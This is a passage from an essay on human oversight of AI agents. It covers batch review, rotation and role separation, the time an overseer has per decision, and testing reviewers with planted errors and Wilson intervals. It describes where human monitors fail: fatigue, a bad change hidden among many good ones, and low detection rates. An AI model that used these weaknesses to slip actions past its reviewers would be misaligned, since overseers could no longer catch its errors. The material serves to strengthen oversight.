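In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the overseer all the changes at once, which saves time. This suits changes that she can still undo, such as edits to a draft, but not payments that have already left the account. She can also miss a single bad change among many good ones.

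Mitchell and colleagues use "rotation" to mean moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Unaided practice is meant to preserve skill over the longer term. Both remedies take a lot of time at first. A buyer who compares bids by hand one afternoon a week spends a tenth of her working time on it.

The argument for separating oversight from other duties is that combining them can create a conflict of interest. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite the best candidates to interviews and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. If correcting unfairness means inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, she cannot fully do both. The bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's experiment faced a similar conflict. Separating the roles can improve the overseer's intentions, but an outsider with no stake in the result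 may also know less about the work.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. Rotation, role separation and planted errors do not depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment of decision, so they still work when she is too tired to notice her own fatigue.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines, and that the harm to their skills is overstated. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan unfolds. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up, and they cite users' own reports of failing attention and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. The contrast with search engines is persuasive,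 but the brain study provides little evidence about whether an experienced overseer would recover with practice.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a more practical objection, that better tools would solve the problem by giving people clearer explanations and fuller records. Several of their own remedies are tools. But an explanation helps only someone who reads it critically, and it can make a wrong answer more convincing. Better software also cannot shorten a shift or change a bonus scheme. In the forcing experiment, explanations reduced overreliance less than methods that made people think, which supports their doubts about explanations.

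Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who hold that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems do what people want. They answer that nobody has shown this will happen, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. They argue that training on human preferences will not remove the need, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on user approval to make agents safe, but it is weaker support for the claim that a person must perform every check. An automated checker can outperform a human reviewer at a particular task even if neither the checker nor the agent is perfect, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands.

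### How much time the overseer has

Before testing an overseer's attention, an organisation can work out whether her job is possible. If she has to make 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, assuming she never takes a break, answers a question or waits for a page to load. With an hour of breaks, she has 63 seconds.

Difficult cases leave less time for the rest. If 20 of the 400 need ten minutes each, they take up 12,000 seconds. Even without breaks, she has about 44 seconds for each of the other 380.

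Forty-four seconds is enough for her to compare an invoice with an order, but not to read a patient's medical history. If a proper review takes five minutes, she can do 96 in a day, less than a quarter of her caseload. The organisation would need five people to review everything, or a reliable way to choose the 96 cases that most need her review. Otherwise, she won't have enough time to oversee the decisions properly, however skilled and willing she is.

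### Testing with planted errors

An overseer who has enough time may not use it well. The organisation can test this by mixing known errors into the work she checks. If it plants 50 errors and she catches 7, her detection rate is 14 per cent.

With so few errors, luck matters. A Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the range of long-run detection rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n the number of planted errors and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

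(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.14 and n = 50, this comes to (0.178 ± 0.104) / 1.077, or about 7 to 26 per cent. The organisation cannot tell whether she catches one error in fourteen or one in four, but it can be fairly confident that she misses most errors like these. If she had caught 1 of 5 in a smaller test, the interval would have run from about 4 to 62 per cent, which is too wide to be much use.

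The result is more useful once the organisation estimates how often real errors occur. If 1 in 100 of the agent's proposals contains a serious error and she decides on 400 proposals a day, she sees 20 serious errors in a five-day week. At a detection rate of 14 per cent, she catches about 3 and lets 17 through.

The test is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones in kind and difficulty. They should also be rare enough that she is no more careful than usual. If the organisation plants four errors a day, which is 1 per cent of her decisions, it will take 13 working days to plant 50. The software must cancel any planted action that she approves, so that a test payment never leaves the account. The organisation must also count the sound proposals she rejects.

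Planted errors also put workers under surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate staff, and that any such measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). Workers who know their employer tracks review time can leave each case open for a minute without reading it. Those whose pay depends on catching planted errors may learn to spot those rather than real mistakes.

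Mitchell and colleagues do not settle how to balance these risks against the benefits. An employer could tell staff that it plants errors, keep the results out of pay and disciplinary decisions, and publish only team results. But team results would not show who needs training, so each worker should at least see their own.

### Acting on a poor result

A rate of 14 per cent does not show that the overseer is careless. If everyone in her position scores about the same, the fault probably lies in the job, and replacing her would change nothing. The four conditions suggest some further tests:

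- Give overseers as long as they want. If they now catch most of the errors, they lacked time.
- Show them the documents behind each proposal. If that helps, they lacked information.
- Compare the first hour of the day with the last. If detection falls, they need breaks or shorter shifts.
- Ask them about the errors they missed. If they noticed some but approved them anyway, they may lack the authority or the motive to object.

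Each test needs many errors, so the organisation should pool several people's results. It should then fix the most likely cause and repeat the original test. Suppose it halves the overseer's caseload and she catches 20 of 50 new errors. The interval is now about 28 to 54 per cent, entirely above the earlier one, so the improvement is probably real. She may still miss more than half of the errors, so a team that relied on her alone would be taking a large risk.

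At that point, the organisation should move the check elsewhere. If the worst errors are payments to the wrong account, it can stop the agent from changing bank details, so nobody has to spot a false number among 400 proposals. It can have software compare each invoice with its order, send the few unusual cases to a specialist with time to study them, and leave reversible decisions to a weekly audit. It should also test the new check with planted errors, because software can miss them too.

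If the overseer no longer provides the protection, the organisation should also stop asking her to sign for it.

Some laws limit this freedom. The EU AI Act, for example, will require competent human overseers for hiring systems, so an employer could not replace them with software alone. The employer would have to add other checks and reduce the number of cases until its overseers could pass the test. If it cannot afford to, the agent is not yet ready for this work.
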